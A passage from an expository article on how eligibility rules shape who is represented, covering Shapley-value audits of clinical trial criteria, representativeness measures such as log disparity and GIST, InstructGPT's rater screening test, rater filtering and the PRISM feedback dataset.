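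The cut-off at zero also suits a sponsor who wants a trial to succeed. The sponsor has a reason to keep a rule with a large negative value, because it excludes patients who would have weakened the result. That same rule should most worry anyone asking whether the result holds for all patients with the disease. An audit of representation can use the same Shapley values, but it should use their absolute values.

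A criterion also can't be judged on survival alone, because many exist to protect patients from side effects. Stanford HAI reports that patients withdrew because of side effects at almost the same rate in trials with strict criteria as in trials with loose ones. This is weak evidence for dropping any particular criterion, because the trials may have differed in other ways.

### Attempts to repeat the method

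*Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (Jreich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to nine multiple myeloma trials, with funding from the drug company Sanofi. The study used two databases of American health records, Flatiron Health and Optum, and repeated each calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much the Shapley values varied. It recommended relaxing or removing a rule if the rule excluded at least 5% of patients and had a Shapley value of −0.01 or higher.

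The gains were much smaller than in lung cancer. In the Flatiron data, the method removed an average of two rules per trial and added 47 patients to the eligible group, an increase of about 20%. The results also depended on the database. Flatiron's data supported keeping a limit on patients' physical functioning in eight of the nine trials, but Optum did not record that measure. Optum's data supported relaxing or removing the exclusion of people with HIV in five of eight trials, while Flatiron's data were inconclusive, possibly because they lacked many patients' medical histories.

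More fundamentally, most of the emulations failed to reproduce the trials' results. In Flatiron's data, only three of the nine gave a significant result in line with the original, and in Optum's only one did. The CASTOR trial had found a hazard ratio of 0.39 for disease progression or death, a large benefit, but its emulation in Flatiron's data gave 1.08, or no benefit. When an emulation misses a known effect that large, an analyst can learn very little from a small change in its result after dropping a rule. Jreich and colleagues also call for a safety analysis before anyone settles on the final criteria.

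In *Data-driven trial design* (2026), Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues at Pfizer applied the method outside cancer. They emulated two trials of the drug dupilumab, one in asthma and one in COPD, a chronic lung disease, and compared the rate of flare-ups on dupilumab with the rate on standard care. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.77 in the COPD trial itself. In the records, it was 0.65 with no criteria, 0.51 with all the criteria they could emulate, and 0.35 with the nine criteria that had negative Shapley values.

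Makgoeng and colleagues describe their final estimates as within 10% of the original trials' results, but their estimate of 0.35 for dupilumab is less than half the randomised trial's 0.77, which implies a far larger benefit. They chose rules that strengthened the apparent benefit. They also could not apply the trial's requirements for eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, which the trial had used to identify the kind of COPD that dupilumab was meant to treat.

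### An audit of any screening rule

The patient counts from the COPD emulation are still a good illustration of a rule-by-rule audit, which has four steps.

1. List every rule and note which ones the data can express. The COPD trial had 47 criteria, and the records could express 29.
2. Apply each rule alone to the same starting population. Record how many people it removes and who they are.
3. Apply all the rules together, then take out one at a time and count the people who return. This identifies rules that add nothing because other rules already exclude the same people.
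4. Recompute the result without each rule. If rules overlap, use Shapley values, and give an interval for each. With 29 rules there are over 500 million combinations, so in practice analysts average over a random sample of orderings.

For the second step, Makgoeng and colleagues began with 388,051 patients, of whom 2,600 took dupilumab. Some of their 29 rules removed most of these patients and others almost no one:

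| Rule | Share of all patients removed | Share of dupilumab patients removed |
|---|---|---|
| History of flare-ups | 68% | 50% |
| No other lung disease | 68% | 86% |
| Time since COPD diagnosis | 43% | 50% |
| History of smoking | 29% | 46% |
| No asthma | 11% | 45% |
| No HIV infection | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Excluding people with asthma removes a small share of all patients but a larger share of those on dupilumab, as the second column shows, probably because many of them were taking the drug for asthma. An audit therefore needs figures for subgroups as well as a total, and an audit of representation would break them down by age, sex and race. Applying all 29 rules left 4,333 patients, or 1.1% of the starting population, while applying the nine selected rules left 31%.

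Step 4 needs outcomes for the people a rule excludes. Health records supply these outcomes for patients, but a developer auditing a screening test for raters would have to collect ratings from some people who failed it.

### Measures of who is missing

An audit compares each group's share of participants, *p*, with its share of the target population, *q*. Several measures summarize this comparison, including the participation-to-prevalence ratio, *p*/*q*.

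Qi, Cahan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying representativeness in randomized clinical trials using machine learning fairness metrics*, start from a different comparison. They treat enrolment as a decision that an algorithm might have made, and ask whether people inside and outside a group had the same chance of being selected. This gives two measures:

$$
\text{log disparity} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad
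\text{normalized parity} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}
$$

Both measures are zero when the group's share of participants matches its share of the population. Log disparity is the logarithm of the ratio between the group's enrolment rate and everyone else's. Qi and colleagues call a group underrepresented when its log disparity is below log 0.8 (−0.22), and highly underrepresented when it is below log 0.6 (−0.51). These thresholds draw on the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for others.

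Lasch and colleagues' figures for the heart-attack trial TASTE provide an example. The target population here is all eligible patients, whether or not they enrolled.

| | Women | Patients with signs of heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants (*p*) | 25.1% | 6.6% |
| Share of all eligible patients (*q*) | 27.9% | 10.7% |
| Participation-to-prevalence ratio | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Log disparity | −0.14 | −0.52 |
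| Normalized parity | −0.14 | −0.42 |

By all the measures, women were represented almost proportionally and patients with heart failure were underrepresented. TASTE enrolled 38% of eligible patients with signs of heart failure and 63% of the others. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.60, and its logarithm is −0.52. Normalized parity is the difference between the two rates, 26 percentage points, divided by the overall enrolment rate of 61%.

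The measures can disagree about large groups. If a group makes up 80% of the population and 67% of participants, its participation-to-prevalence ratio is 0.84, within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. But its members enroll at about half the rate of everyone else, so its log disparity is −0.68, well past the threshold for high underrepresentation.

The generalizability index for study traits (GIST) applies to written criteria, so designers can use it before a trial enrols anyone. Sun, Butler and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Systematic Assessment of Clinical Trial Population Representativeness*, describe the original version, which covers one trait, such as age, across many trials of the same disease. For each range of values *j*,

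$$
\text{GIST} = \sum_j (\text{share of patients in } j) \times (\text{share of trials that accept } j)
$$

Suppose half of patients are under 65, 30% are 65 to 74, and 20% are 75 or older. Suppose also that all trials accept the youngest group, 60% of trials accept the middle group, and 20% accept the oldest. GIST is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient would meet a randomly chosen trial's age limits.

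A later version, GIST 2.0, scores a single trial on all its criteria together. Sun and colleagues use a similar score, in which patients with unusual combinations of characteristics get smaller weights. The score is the total weight of the patients who meet every criterion, divided by the total weight of the pool. Excluding an unusual patient therefore lowers the score less than excluding a typical one. Suppose eight typical patients each have a weight of 1 and two unusual patients each have a weight of 0.5. A trial that excludes only the two unusual patients scores 8/9, or 0.89, although it excludes a fifth of the pool. In an audit of who is missing, analysts should also report the unweighted share of patients who meet every criterion.

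Sun and colleagues scored 782 COVID-19 trials and 3,827 type 2 diabetes trials against one hospital's records. The median scores were 0.02 and 0.03 out of 1. Some scores were low because of gaps in the records, since no patient can match a criterion about something the hospital never recorded. Relaxing criteria can raise such scores. In the dupilumab emulations, GIST 2.0 for age, sex, race and ethnicity rose from 0.12 to 0.31 in COPD and to 0.58 in asthma.

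### Eligible patients and enrolled patients

A GIST score can predict who will take part only if the people who enrol resemble the people who are eligible. *Translating evidence into practice* (Averitt, Weng and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do in four trials. The researchers turned each trial's published criteria into database queries, ran them on patient records at a Columbia University hospital, and compared the matching patients with the trial's participants.

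In ACCOMPLISH, a blood-pressure trial, 66% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 18% of the hospital's patients with high blood pressure and 60% of those who met the trial's criteria. The criteria therefore accounted for most of the difference in age, but none of the difference in sex. Women made up 39% of the trial, 68% of the hospital's patients and 70% of those who met the criteria. In a trial for older people with diabetes, participants had been diagnosed an average of 8.7 years earlier, compared with 4.0 years for the hospital's patients and 3.3 years for those who met the criteria.

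Recruitment and consent probably explain only part of these gaps. The records came from a single New York hospital, mostly from emergency and inpatient visits, and queries cannot apply a criterion that depends on a doctor's judgement, such as an expected survival of two years. In one trial of patients with diabetic kidney disease, 93% of participants took blood-pressure drugs, against 4% of the supposedly matching hospital patients, more likely because the records omitted prescriptions than because the patients were untreated. TASTE is better evidence, because its participants and non-participants came from the same registry, and many of the non-participants had been too ill to consent.

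Doctors may also leave frail patients out of trials even when they meet every criterion. In *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest this as one reason cancer patients often do worse than trials predict. They emulated 11 cancer trials, five in lung cancer, and used a machine-learning model to sort patients into thirds by risk of death. In the high-risk third, median survival on the new treatment averaged 62% below the trial's figure. Applying the strict criteria instead of a few key ones changed the gain in median survival by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons.

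Three months is a generous margin, since high-risk patients in most of the trials gained less than that in total. The comparisons were also made within each third, so they could not show how strict criteria change the mix of patients. That effect may be substantial, because over 90% of low-risk patients met the strict criteria but only about 60% of high-risk patients did. The records do not include whom doctors invited, so selection by doctors is an inference. *Comparison of Clinical Characteristics Between Clinical Trial Participants and Nonparticipants* notes that cancer trial participants tend to be younger and have better prognoses, which makes the inference plausible.

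These findings also qualify Trial Pathfinder's, because a hazard ratio can stay the same while the benefit in months shrinks. If the risk of death is constant over time, a hazard ratio of 0.7 adds 4.3 months to a median survival of 10 months, but only 1.3 months to a median of 3 months. In KEYNOTE-189, a lung-cancer immunotherapy trial, the new treatment added 11.4 months to median survival. In the emulation, it added 4.0 months for low-risk patients, 1.4 for medium-risk and 0.4 for high-risk. Even the low-risk patients gained much less than the trial's participants, so prognosis cannot fully explain the difference. Unmeasured differences between the treatment groups may have contributed.

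If doctors favor fitter patients, doubling the eligible pool will not double the number of frail patients who enrol. A sponsor that relaxes its criteria would also need to record whom doctors approach, who declines and why.

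## The screening test for InstructGPT's raters

Rater pools, like clinical trials, have eligibility criteria. The best-documented early example is the pool for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions and the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose the raters, including the rules, the cut-offs and some facts about the people who passed. It is not a guide to how OpenAI or anyone else recruits raters today.

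### Forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The contractors wrote sample answers, ranked the models' answers and carried out the main evaluations. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, so the contractors probably supplied several hundred thousand comparisons.

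Candidates first took a four-part screening test. The cut-offs were soft, and the final choice of raters was subjective. The last column of the table is an inference about whom each criterion might exclude.

| Criterion | Soft cut-off | Who might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the researchers on which texts are sensitive | 75% | People who take offence at different things |
| Agreement with the researchers on how to rank answers | 75% | People who prefer another style or length |
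| Replies to sensitive prompts, scored by the researchers | 6 out of 7 | People with weaker English or other ideas of tact |
| Self-assessed ability to spot sensitive speech about various groups | None given | People who are modest about what they know |

For the fourth criterion, which was meant to broaden the pool, OpenAI asked candidates which topics and cultures they felt comfortable judging. It wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive content about many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

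A 75% cut-off is stricter than it looks, because it may have required candidates to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation, the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, although the tasks differed and the screening test may have used clearer cases.

Information about the people who passed comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey with 19 responses. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or over, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, with 22% each (about four people), followed by Americans with 17%. If the other raters were also all under 65, the participation-to-prevalence ratio for people aged 65 or over was zero whatever the target population, and weighting could not have corrected that. For other groups, the ratio depends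 on the target population, which is unclear. OpenAI's customers at the time were not a natural choice, because most came off a waitlist that began with OpenAI's employees and was biased towards their networks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them.

Coyne quotes the 2020 summarization team as wanting summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", which makes the researchers' opinion the standard, as in much of the InstructGPT test. In contrast, for its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic picked raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, banned a few whose work was very poor, and mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This eligibility criterion probably favored fluent and educated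 writers, but it did not directly select for agreement with the researchers.

### Raters who skipped the test

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether people who had not trained InstructGPT also preferred it to GPT-3. They hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and used none of their labels for training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training raters did. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the training raters.

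Each agreement figure describes agreement *within* one group, so both figures can be high even when the two groups have opposite preferences. In the earlier example, members of group A pick a blunt answer 80% of the time and members of group B pick it 20% of the time. Two members of group A agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and so do two members of group B, but a member of group A and a member of group B agree only 32% of the time.

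The unscreened raters agreed with one another more than the screened raters did, which is somewhat surprising because a test that rewards agreement with the researchers should select raters who also agree with one another. Perhaps raters chosen for their sensitivity to harm see more to disagree about, or perhaps the two groups judged different answers. Either way, the figures are not evidence that screening made the labels more uniform.

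The comparison with GPT-3 is better evidence because both groups were asked the same question, but the question was easy. Training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, largely because GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts. People with very different values can agree that this is a bad answer. Only 11% of the test prompts asked for opinionated content and fewer than 1% for a moral judgement, so disagreements on such prompts would barely change the overall rate. It would be fairer to report results on those prompts separately, and to compare two competent answers that differ in tone or in what they refuse.

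A second experiment split the training raters into five groups. Reward models trained on four groups predicted the choices of the fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. (An appendix to the paper appears to swap these two figures by mistake.) The drop is small, and the higher figure is close to the rate at which two training raters agreed with each other. But all the raters had passed the screening test, so the experiment shows only that the reward models had not simply memorised individual raters' tastes.

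In clinical-trial terms, the held-out raters skipped one stage of selection but went through the others. They still came from a source population of people who look for online piecework through two companies and can do it in English. If that population differs from the public in age, education or politics, the held-out raters probably differ in the same way. Similarly, a hospital that tested a drug on patients who had narrowly missed its trial's criteria would learn something about the criteria, but nothing about people who never visit the hospital. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users, and prompts on which people disagree, need more study.

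### An audit of the four rules

Researchers have audited clinical trial criteria one rule at a time, and the same method would suit this test well. The audit matters most for the two agreement criteria, because they can exclude people for their opinions while appearing to measure competence.

Suppose the ranking test has 40 comparisons. On 28 of them, one answer is plainly better, and all candidates match the researchers 85% of the time. The other 12 are matters of taste, and candidates from group A match the researchers on 80% of those, compared with 40% for group B. Expected agreement is about 84% for group A and 72% for group B. With a firm cut-off at 75%, or 30 matches out of 40, about 95% of group A would pass but only 37% of group B, although both groups are equally good at recognising a bad answer. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the US "80 percent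 rule". Weighting could not fix this, because the members of group B who pass would tend to share the researchers' taste.

An auditor would need several records that hiring teams have little reason to keep:

- every candidate's score on each criterion, item by item, including the candidates who failed;
- each candidate's age, country, education and first language, held apart from the hiring decision but linked to the scores by a code;
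- who received an invitation, who declined, and who left or lost the job later;
- which rater produced each label.

As in a trial audit, the auditor would first count how many people each criterion removes from each group, both alone and combined with the other criteria. This requires the full list of candidates, because the 40 who passed are too few to divide into groups. Item-by-item scores would also help by showing whether a group lost points on clear errors or on matters of taste.

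The auditor would then compare labels by having several raters who passed and several who failed judge the same answers to a few hundred prompts, with extra prompts on sensitive or opinionated subjects. The auditor would compute the majority choice with everyone included, and again with each rule applied, to see which rules change the outcome. If many choices change, the developer could retrain the reward model separately on each set of labels and see which answers score higher or lower.

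The original InstructGPT data could not support this kind of audit. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most comparisons, so removing a rater deletes labels instead of changing a majority. The survey was anonymous, so its answers cannot be linked to labels, which also rules out post-stratification. Ouyang and colleagues report no such audit, and they don't give the number of candidates, the pass rate for each criterion, or any information about those who failed. But they did have unscreened raters, and comparing those raters' choices with the screened group's on each prompt would have been a good start.

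### What filtering does to the labels

Developers can also remove raters after they finish rating. They usually want to exclude spammers, who click through without reading, but many filters identify spammers by how their labels differ from everyone else's. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such filters on two datasets whose makers had kept and marked the spammers' responses. The datasets were DICES, a collection of safety ratings, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers' opinions about their working conditions.

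The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority. Once they had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. In the crowdworker survey, where 19% of respondents were spammers, no filter ever classified people more accurately than counting everyone as genuine. The filters mostly assume that spammers answer at random, but most real spammers looked like ordinary raters, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks the most common answer often agrees with the majority, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove an honest rater who disagrees.

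Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only two were available with the records they needed. Most public datasets lack information on spammers, and when the team asked other researchers for unfiltered data, it had often been lost. An audit of screening rules would probably face the same problem.

Filtering out people for inconsistency sounds safer than filtering them out for disagreement. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of inconsistency that might justify such a filter. One rater in PRISM scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls a harm score of 100, and a reworded version a score of 0. If people have no settled opinion on a question, a developer who trains on their answers is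 fitting noise, however representative the people are.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of such a filter on the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which was built to study disagreement. The same 100 people scored each of its 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped this majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

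That figure appears to combine the results of two different filters. According to the paper's appendix, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half of raters remained, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half remained. Together these are 28 of 150 prompts, or just under 19%. A developer would use only the first filter, which flipped about 11% of labels. That filter also removed half the raters, although the paper's discussion describes removing "only the most inconsistent" ones.

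Even 11% may be more than a developer would see with ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. Nearly two-thirds were designed to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a few votes can change the majority. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among random sets of prompts. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 will look less consistent than someone who gives both 90, but may be judging each case on its merits. Most raters' scores varied less within a theme than in the random sets, so the half of raters that the filter removed must have included many who were not answering haphazardly.

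The direction of the change matters more than its size, because raters in the consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the others therefore makes the labels stricter. A developer who treated this removal as routine quality control would change the model's safety policy without noticing.

An audit that only counted people by group would also miss the filter's effect. Age, sex, race, education, income and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter could change the labels while leaving the demographic mix nearly intact. Post-stratification on those characteristics could not reverse the change. Li and colleagues found that more educated raters gave lower harm scores, which is a reason to wonder about a pool as educated as InstructGPT's, but demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in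 scores, or 7% with their interactions. An audit therefore needs to count raters by group, but recomputing the labels matters more.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. It might, if the people removed really had no opinion. The safest course for a developer is to keep every response, mark the doubtful ones, and train models both with and without them.

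### Which raters need to resemble the public

There is a good case that a selective pool often isn't a problem, although the discussion so far assumes it is. Coyne makes that case clearly in his account of what raters are for. He gives raters three roles, and the table splits one of them, supplying evidence, into two rather different tasks.

| What the raters do | Coyne's example | Suitable raters | Representative pool? |
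|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Whoever best predicts the designers' view | Not needed |
| Supply evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant expertise | Not needed |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | A cross-section of the community, or good judges of its opinion | Usually needed |
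| Hold authority over the system | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | A random or representative selection | Needed |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly under the first role, and Ouyang and colleagues encourage this reading. They say they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the raters' job is to apply a policy someone else wrote, a 75% agreement test is a sensible way to choose them, and a random sample of the public would do the job worse.

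There are other arguments for selecting raters. A small team working full-time can ask questions and learn complicated instructions. Harmful content can be hard to recognise, and some tasks, such as checking a medication dose, require expertise. Coyne adds that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds to people. He also thinks it may be desirable for responsibility to stay with the developer, because a company that openly imposes its own judgement can't blame its raters when the model causes harm.

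This defence works only if the raters are extending the designers' judgement, and InstructGPT's instructions were mixed on this point. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. That question is about the rater's own taste, and it came up in cases where tastes are likely to differ. Coyne notes a similar confusion in the selection criteria. Testing whether candidates can identify offensive speech about different groups treats them as independent observers, but testing whether they agree with the researchers treats them as stand-ins for the researchers and lowers the score of a candidate who sees something the researchers missed.

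A developer that screens raters this way also cannot claim to speak for the public. Coyne calls mixing extension and authority flatly inconsistent, because raters chosen for agreeing with the designers have no independent mandate. Ouyang and colleagues made no such claim, and wrote that they were not presenting their researchers, raters or customers as the right source of preferences. A company that described similar data as "human values" would be misrepresenting its own choices as other people's.

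The pluralist reply questions selection even where the raters' task is factual. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, the philosophers of science González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that people notice different things depending on their position in society, so a group with similar backgrounds tends to share blind spots that its members cannot find by trying harder. Their example is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy concentrated on males until more women entered the field. If the same holds for harmful text, a test of agreement with a few researchers selects raters who share the researchers' blind spots, and high agreement among those raters can be mistaken for accuracy.

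Their criticism of the InstructGPT pool is partly mistaken. They describe it as almost half American and a third Filipino, but the survey they reproduce gives 17% and 22%. Their larger argument does not depend on those figures. It is most convincing for judgements of harm, which depend on knowing how a remark or piece of advice affects people in different circumstances. It is much less convincing for the medication dose, where more viewpoints add little to a pharmacist's answer. It also supports variety more than proportional representation, because a pool could match the population exactly and still contain only one or two people from a small group that a particular harm affects. Coyne accepts this point for evidence about harm, and Ouyang and colleagues themselves suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

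González Barman, Lohse and de Regt accept screening but mainly want to change who writes the test. They propose that a panel with varied backgrounds and values decide the instructions, interpret them in difficult cases and handle raters who depart from them. They accept that developers may need to test competence and exclude some views, such as racist ones, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for setting limits. They doubt that anyone could assemble a pool of raters representative of the whole world. They also don't think that collecting feedback from ordinary users solves the problem, because the people who use a chatbot and rate its answers are self-selected.

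So the two sides disagree more about who may decide what counts as a good answer than about whether raters should be selected. Coyne suggests using different raters for different tasks, such as trained staff for tone, experts for facts and a representative sample for contested political questions, with separate instructions and checks for each group. This would cost more, and it doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting results, for instance when the public wants a direct answer that the developer considers harmful. But a single overall score already combines such judgments, and no one has to state how they are weighted.

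Researchers can also test how much the choice of raters matters in a given case. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt suggest varying the mix of raters, beginning with pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups, and measuring how much the model's answers change. To do that, researchers need to know who gave each rating, which they could not learn from OpenAI's anonymous survey.

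## PRISM: feedback from 75 countries

PRISM, unlike the InstructGPT data, links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In November and December 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings.

Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then aimed to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something that divides people in their community or country. In each conversation, the participant typed an opening prompt and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number.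 The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. Participants got no guidelines on what a good answer looks like, so their ratings reflected their own opinions rather than a developer's policy.

All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific supplied samples of 386 people for the United States and 341 for the United Kingdom, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The others joined through separate country studies. There were 33 studies in all, including the American and British ones and a single study for Asia. Kirk and colleagues allocated places so that each world region would have a similar number of participants, and balanced men and women where they could.

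The models in PRISM, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now badly out of date, so their ranking is no guide to which model to use today. Researchers still use PRISM because of its rater profiles. According to *PEARL* (2026), a paper on personalised models, it is the only public dataset in which the same person scores several answers to one prompt on a scale and also completes a survey of preferences. Chatbot Arena has many more votes between pairs of models, but they are anonymous, so researchers cannot group or reweight its voters. PRISM's main drawback for an audit is that participants wrote their own prompts. As *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out, this means that different users' prompts do not overlap, so researchers can rarely compare two people's scores for the same answer.

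### Who is still missing

The 75 countries are where participants were born, and 23 of them had only one participant each. Participants lived in only 38 countries, and nearly half of the participants lived in the US or the UK.

The table divides several groups' shares of PRISM by their shares of the world's population. PRISM was not meant to match the world's population, but that is a reasonable target for a chatbot that people use almost everywhere. The world shares are round estimates, which are precise enough because the ratios are so far apart.

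| Group | Share of PRISM | Share of world population | Participation-to-prevalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK residents | 22.7% | 0.85% | 27 |
| US residents | 25.7% | 4.2% | 6 |
| South African residents | 5.7% | 0.8% | 7 |
| Residents of the rest of Africa | 0.1% (2 people) | 17% | 0.01 |
| Residents of Asia outside the Middle East | 1.2% (18 people) | 55% | 0.02 |
| Residents of India | 0% | 18% | 0 |
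| Christians | 32.5% | 29% | 1.1 |
| Muslims | 2.1% | 25% | 0.08 |
| Hindus | 0.3% (5 people) | 15% | 0.02 |
| Women | 47.9% | 50% | 0.96 |
| People aged 65 or over | 7.1% | 14% of adults | 0.5 |

PRISM did well on gender, and its 106 participants aged 65 or over are an improvement on InstructGPT's survey, which found none. Its geographic gaps are very large, and broad categories can easily hide them. Africa as a whole has a ratio of about 0.3, but South Africans are overrepresented sevenfold and people from the rest of the continent are nearly absent.

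Most of these gaps started with Prolific's membership. When Kirk and colleagues were recruiting, Prolific listed about 112,000 fluent English speakers in the countries they used, and 68% of them lived in the US or the UK. All the eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues used quotas to bring the American and British share down to 48%, but they couldn't recruit people who weren't on the platform.

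The eligibility criteria then narrowed the pool further:

- Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text in PRISM is in English.
- They had to be at least 18. About 30% of the world's people are younger than that, and many of them use chatbots.
- They needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the task did not work on a phone. This excludes people whose only internet access is a phone.
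- Their Prolific profile had to show that they were born in the country where they lived.

Kirk and colleagues added the last rule to avoid a sample full of expatriates. It probably did so in the Asian study, since it cut the pool from 196 people to 32. But it also excludes immigrants, whom a census counts, and it removed 5% of the American pool and 10% of the British one. Even so, 179 participants born elsewhere got through, some probably because their profiles were out of date.

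Those who pass all four rules are still people who look for paid online studies. In PRISM, 59% of participants had a university degree and 84% had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. When asked what they used language models for, some said they had encountered them in Prolific studies.

The two census-matched samples also have gaps. Prolific matched age, ethnicity and gender separately, not in combination, and it reassigns places that take too long to fill, such as those for people over 65. The American sample had too many white and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues tried to correct both samples by selecting participants to match the census for each combination of age, ethnicity and gender. This reduced the American sample from 297 usable participants to 230 and the British one from 283 to 243. Some groups still differed from the census by up to seven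 percentage points, and some combinations, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54, had no participants to select.

Combinations of demographic traits can affect how people rate models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how often different groups of Americans rated two models as tied. For groups defined by age and ethnicity, 41% of the variation came from particular combinations of the two, beyond what each contributed separately. For age and politics, the figure was only 7%.

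### Why weights cannot fill the gaps

A post-stratification weight is the inverse of the participation-to-prevalence ratio, so each of PRISM's five Hindu participants would get a weight of about 45, and together they would supply 15% of the result. This correction alone would cut the effective sample size from 1,500 to about 200. None of the five lived in India, where most of the world's Hindus live, so the weighted result would depend heavily on a few people who may be quite unlike those they represent.

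The ratio is zero for residents of India, so calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. An analyst can avoid this by merging India into a larger category. If that category is Asia outside the Middle East, 11 people in Japan and seven in South Korea represent the whole region, with a weight of about 46 each. This assumes that Indians would have answered as those 18 people did. Using the nine participants who were born in India and live elsewhere would instead assume that they answered as residents of India would have. PRISM has no data to check either assumption.

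### What people asked and which models they preferred

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test whether different people raise different topics with a language model. They sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. For each topic, they estimated how a participant's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion changed the chance of raising it, allowing for the type of conversation. At the 1% level, 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Identity therefore does affect what people ask, but most combinations of trait and topic showed no clear effect.

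Some links between participants' backgrounds and the topics they raised are unsurprising. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds often wrote similar prompts. When Kirk and colleagues examined small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. One cluster of prompts about whether God exists included seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

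When a group is missing from a dataset, some of its questions can therefore be missing too, and reweighting the ratings cannot add them. "Waitangi", from the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, was one of the most common words that appeared in PRISM's prompts but not in two other datasets. It probably appeared because 77 people in New Zealand took part.

In their second study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, chosen so that each person contributed equal numbers of the three conversation types. They counted a higher score as a win and scores within about five points as a tie. Their ranking method resembles the one Google first used for web pages. Each model is ranked by how often an imaginary person would end up there if they moved from model to model, tending towards models that beat the current one.

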